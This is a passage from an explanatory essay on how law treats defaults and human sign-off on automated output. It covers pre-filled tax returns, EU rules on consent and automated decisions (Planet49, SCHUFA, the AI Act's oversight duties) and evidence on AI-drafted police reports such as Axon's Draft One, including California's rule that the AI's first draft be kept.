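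If the figure is too high, the taxpayer also has to find the mistake before she can claim back what she overpaid, generally within three years of filing. Either way, the law treats her signature as a statement about every box, including those she never looked at. In Finland, people with a correct pre-filled return did not have to file, so even not responding could count as an answer.

### When silence is not consent

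European consumer and data protection law often takes the opposite approach and holds the business that set the default responsible when a customer overlooks it. In *Planet49* (2019), an online lottery's entry page had a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies that let advertisers track players' browsing. Players could untick the box, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that leaving it ticked was not valid consent.

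Its reasoning was that a player who read the text and agreed would leave the same record as one who never noticed the box, so the company could not show that anyone had consented. Review is hard to measure for a similar reason. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes also do not count as consent.

Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive applies a similar rule to extra charges. Suppose an airline's booking page adds €20 of luggage insurance unless the passenger unticks a box. The airline needs her express consent to the extra payment, and if it inferred that consent because she left the box ticked, she can get the €20 back. She doesn't have to prove that she overlooked the box or that the insurance was bad value.

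These rules would make little sense for a pre-filled salary, which is a fact that a person's employer may know as well as she does. Consent depends on what she wants, and if she hasn't decided, nobody else can give it by ticking a box for her. The rules also cover only some commercial defaults. A sponsored book at the top of a list adds no charge and involves no pre-ticked box, so a ban on pre-ticked consent doesn't apply to it, although laws on misleading advertising may.

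### When a score is already the decision

A company might try to avoid responsibility by having an employee approve whatever its software recommends. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The company could argue that this rule doesn't apply because the employee makes the final choice.

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the company gave only general information. It argued that it merely supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling.

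The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because only the bank had made a decision, and it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

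In terms of the pull formula, a score with a weight near 1 can count as the decision even if a bank employee signs the letter. The court did not say how high the weight must be. The ruling concerned credit scores, but a similar argument could apply to a company that ranks job applicants for an employer, since participants in the hiring experiment usually followed severely biased recommendations. An employer that often rejects the ranking would be in a stronger position than the bank.

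### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that build and use such systems. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

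High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act's list doesn't expressly mention pre-filling tax returns or drafting police reports.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

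Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could try to meet its awareness requirement with a warning or a training video, but in the experiments on AI drafts, warnings did not protect writers from biased suggestions. Measuring what share of planted errors reviewers catch would better show whether the oversight is effective.

### What a police officer signs

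AI-drafted police reports combine these problems. Prosecutors use a police report to decide on charges, and defence lawyers check it for inconsistencies, often months after the event. The officer who signs it may have to defend it in court.

Draft One, a product from the body-camera maker Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera. The officer enters details such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest, and a language model drafts the report. According to *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), the officer must then review, edit and approve the report, acknowledge that AI drafted it, and confirm its accuracy under oath. Axon also describes a feature that puts deliberate errors in the draft for the officer to correct.

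Fortune (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant who got an AI draft of a report in eight seconds instead of spending 30 to 45 minutes writing it himself. He called the draft completely accurate. It even included another officer's remark about the colour of the suspects' car, which the sergeant did not remember hearing.

The remark could help an investigation, and anyone can check it against the recording. But if the sergeant signs the report without listening again, he is vouching for something he knows only from the draft. A reader would have no reason to treat the sentence about the remark differently from those about things the sergeant remembers.

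The draft may also affect what an officer remembers later. In the Just Science podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist and former officer Ian Adams argues that people remember a report better if they wrote it than if they reviewed it. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, says the worst outcome would be an officer testifying, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." Both men draw mainly on experience and general research on writing, since nobody in the discussion cites a test of officers' memory for AI-drafted reports.

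A transcript also leaves out things the officer saw but nobody mentioned, such as a suspect's nervous gestures, so officers in the Draft One trial learned to describe their actions and observations aloud while the camera was recording. As with the doctors' drafts, the reviewer has to add what is missing.

### Whether the drafts save time or improve reports

Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said colleagues using Draft One spent 82% less time on reports. Adams and his team tested the product with 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, randomly assigning 42 of them to use it. Reports there had previously averaged about 55 minutes, so an 82% saving would have been about 45 minutes. Across 755 reports, they found no significant difference in how long reports took.

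The trial was designed to include enough reports to detect a saving of ten minutes. It may have been less sensitive than planned, because the calculation treated each report as independent even though the same officers wrote several. It would still almost certainly have detected a saving of 45 minutes.

Adams says on Just Science that about half of the officers who used the tool told the researchers it had saved them time, which he attributes to wishful thinking. Some of them may have been right, because an average saving of zero can include officers who saved time and others who lost it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the deputy chief said that reviewing the reports took up some of the time saved by drafting them with the tool.

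The results for other systems differ. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), officers using a different drafting system estimated that it saved them about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of their usual time. Experts also compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which had used the system, and rated the assisted ones significantly higher for terminology. By contrast, The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports on a British pilot that turned interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements, and says the AI's statements were less readable than officers' own.

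The best evidence on the quality of Draft One reports comes from a blind comparison by Adams et al., in which 92 police supervisors rated 80 reports from the Manchester trial. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, reports that 20 of these were AI-assisted. The supervisors could not tell which ones, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. They approved about 22% of the AI-assisted reports and about 22% of the others.

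The accuracy result is not conclusive, because it had a p-value of 0.038 and was one of six ratings. If the tool made no difference and the ratings were independent, at least one of the six would have a p-value that low about a fifth of the time. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not how well it matched the event.

The ACLU takes the lower ratings as a sign that experienced police managers recognise the weaknesses of AI reports. But although the supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, they sent them back no more often than the others. A second signature may therefore add little protection against a problem that the first reviewer missed.

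The COPS Office, part of the US Department of Justice, reports that the police chief in Boulder, Colorado, had seen no problems since introducing Draft One in January 2024. His department extended it from minor incidents to all reports after prosecutors praised the quality of the early ones. The supervisors in the blind study could not identify AI-assisted reports, so readers' favourable impressions are weak evidence that the content is right.

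### California's rule on the first draft

Section 13663 of the California Penal Code requires police agencies to have a policy that AI-assisted reports name the program and carry a prominent notice. The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The officer remains responsible, as the taxpayer does under tax law, but the rule also creates evidence about how she arrived at the final text.

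The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also record who used the AI and which footage the AI worked from. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so if she corrects an error in it, a lawyer presumably cannot present that error as her earlier, contradictory account. EFF supported the law because judges and defence lawyers could compare the draft with the final report and see which parts the officer wrote.

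Suppose a recording shows a man walking quickly away from a shop. The AI draft of the police report says he "fled", and the officer signs the report with that word in it. If she had written the report without a draft, a court would assume that she chose the word because of what she saw, but now a defence lawyer can ask whether she would have used it herself. The choice of word could matter a great deal to the man. In a California Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association warned that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

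The draft doesn't show why the officer kept the word "fled." She may have watched the recording again and decided the word was fair, or she may have skimmed the page. The draft looks the same either way, and the law doesn't define an adequate review. In the pull formula, California preserves the draft (d) and the signed report (r). The footage can sometimes supply x, but not for things the camera missed.

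Adams suggests on Just Science that officers begin with their own notes or a spoken account, let the AI turn these into prose, and then edit every sentence. If the agency also kept the notes, a court could see what the officer remembered before reading the AI's version.
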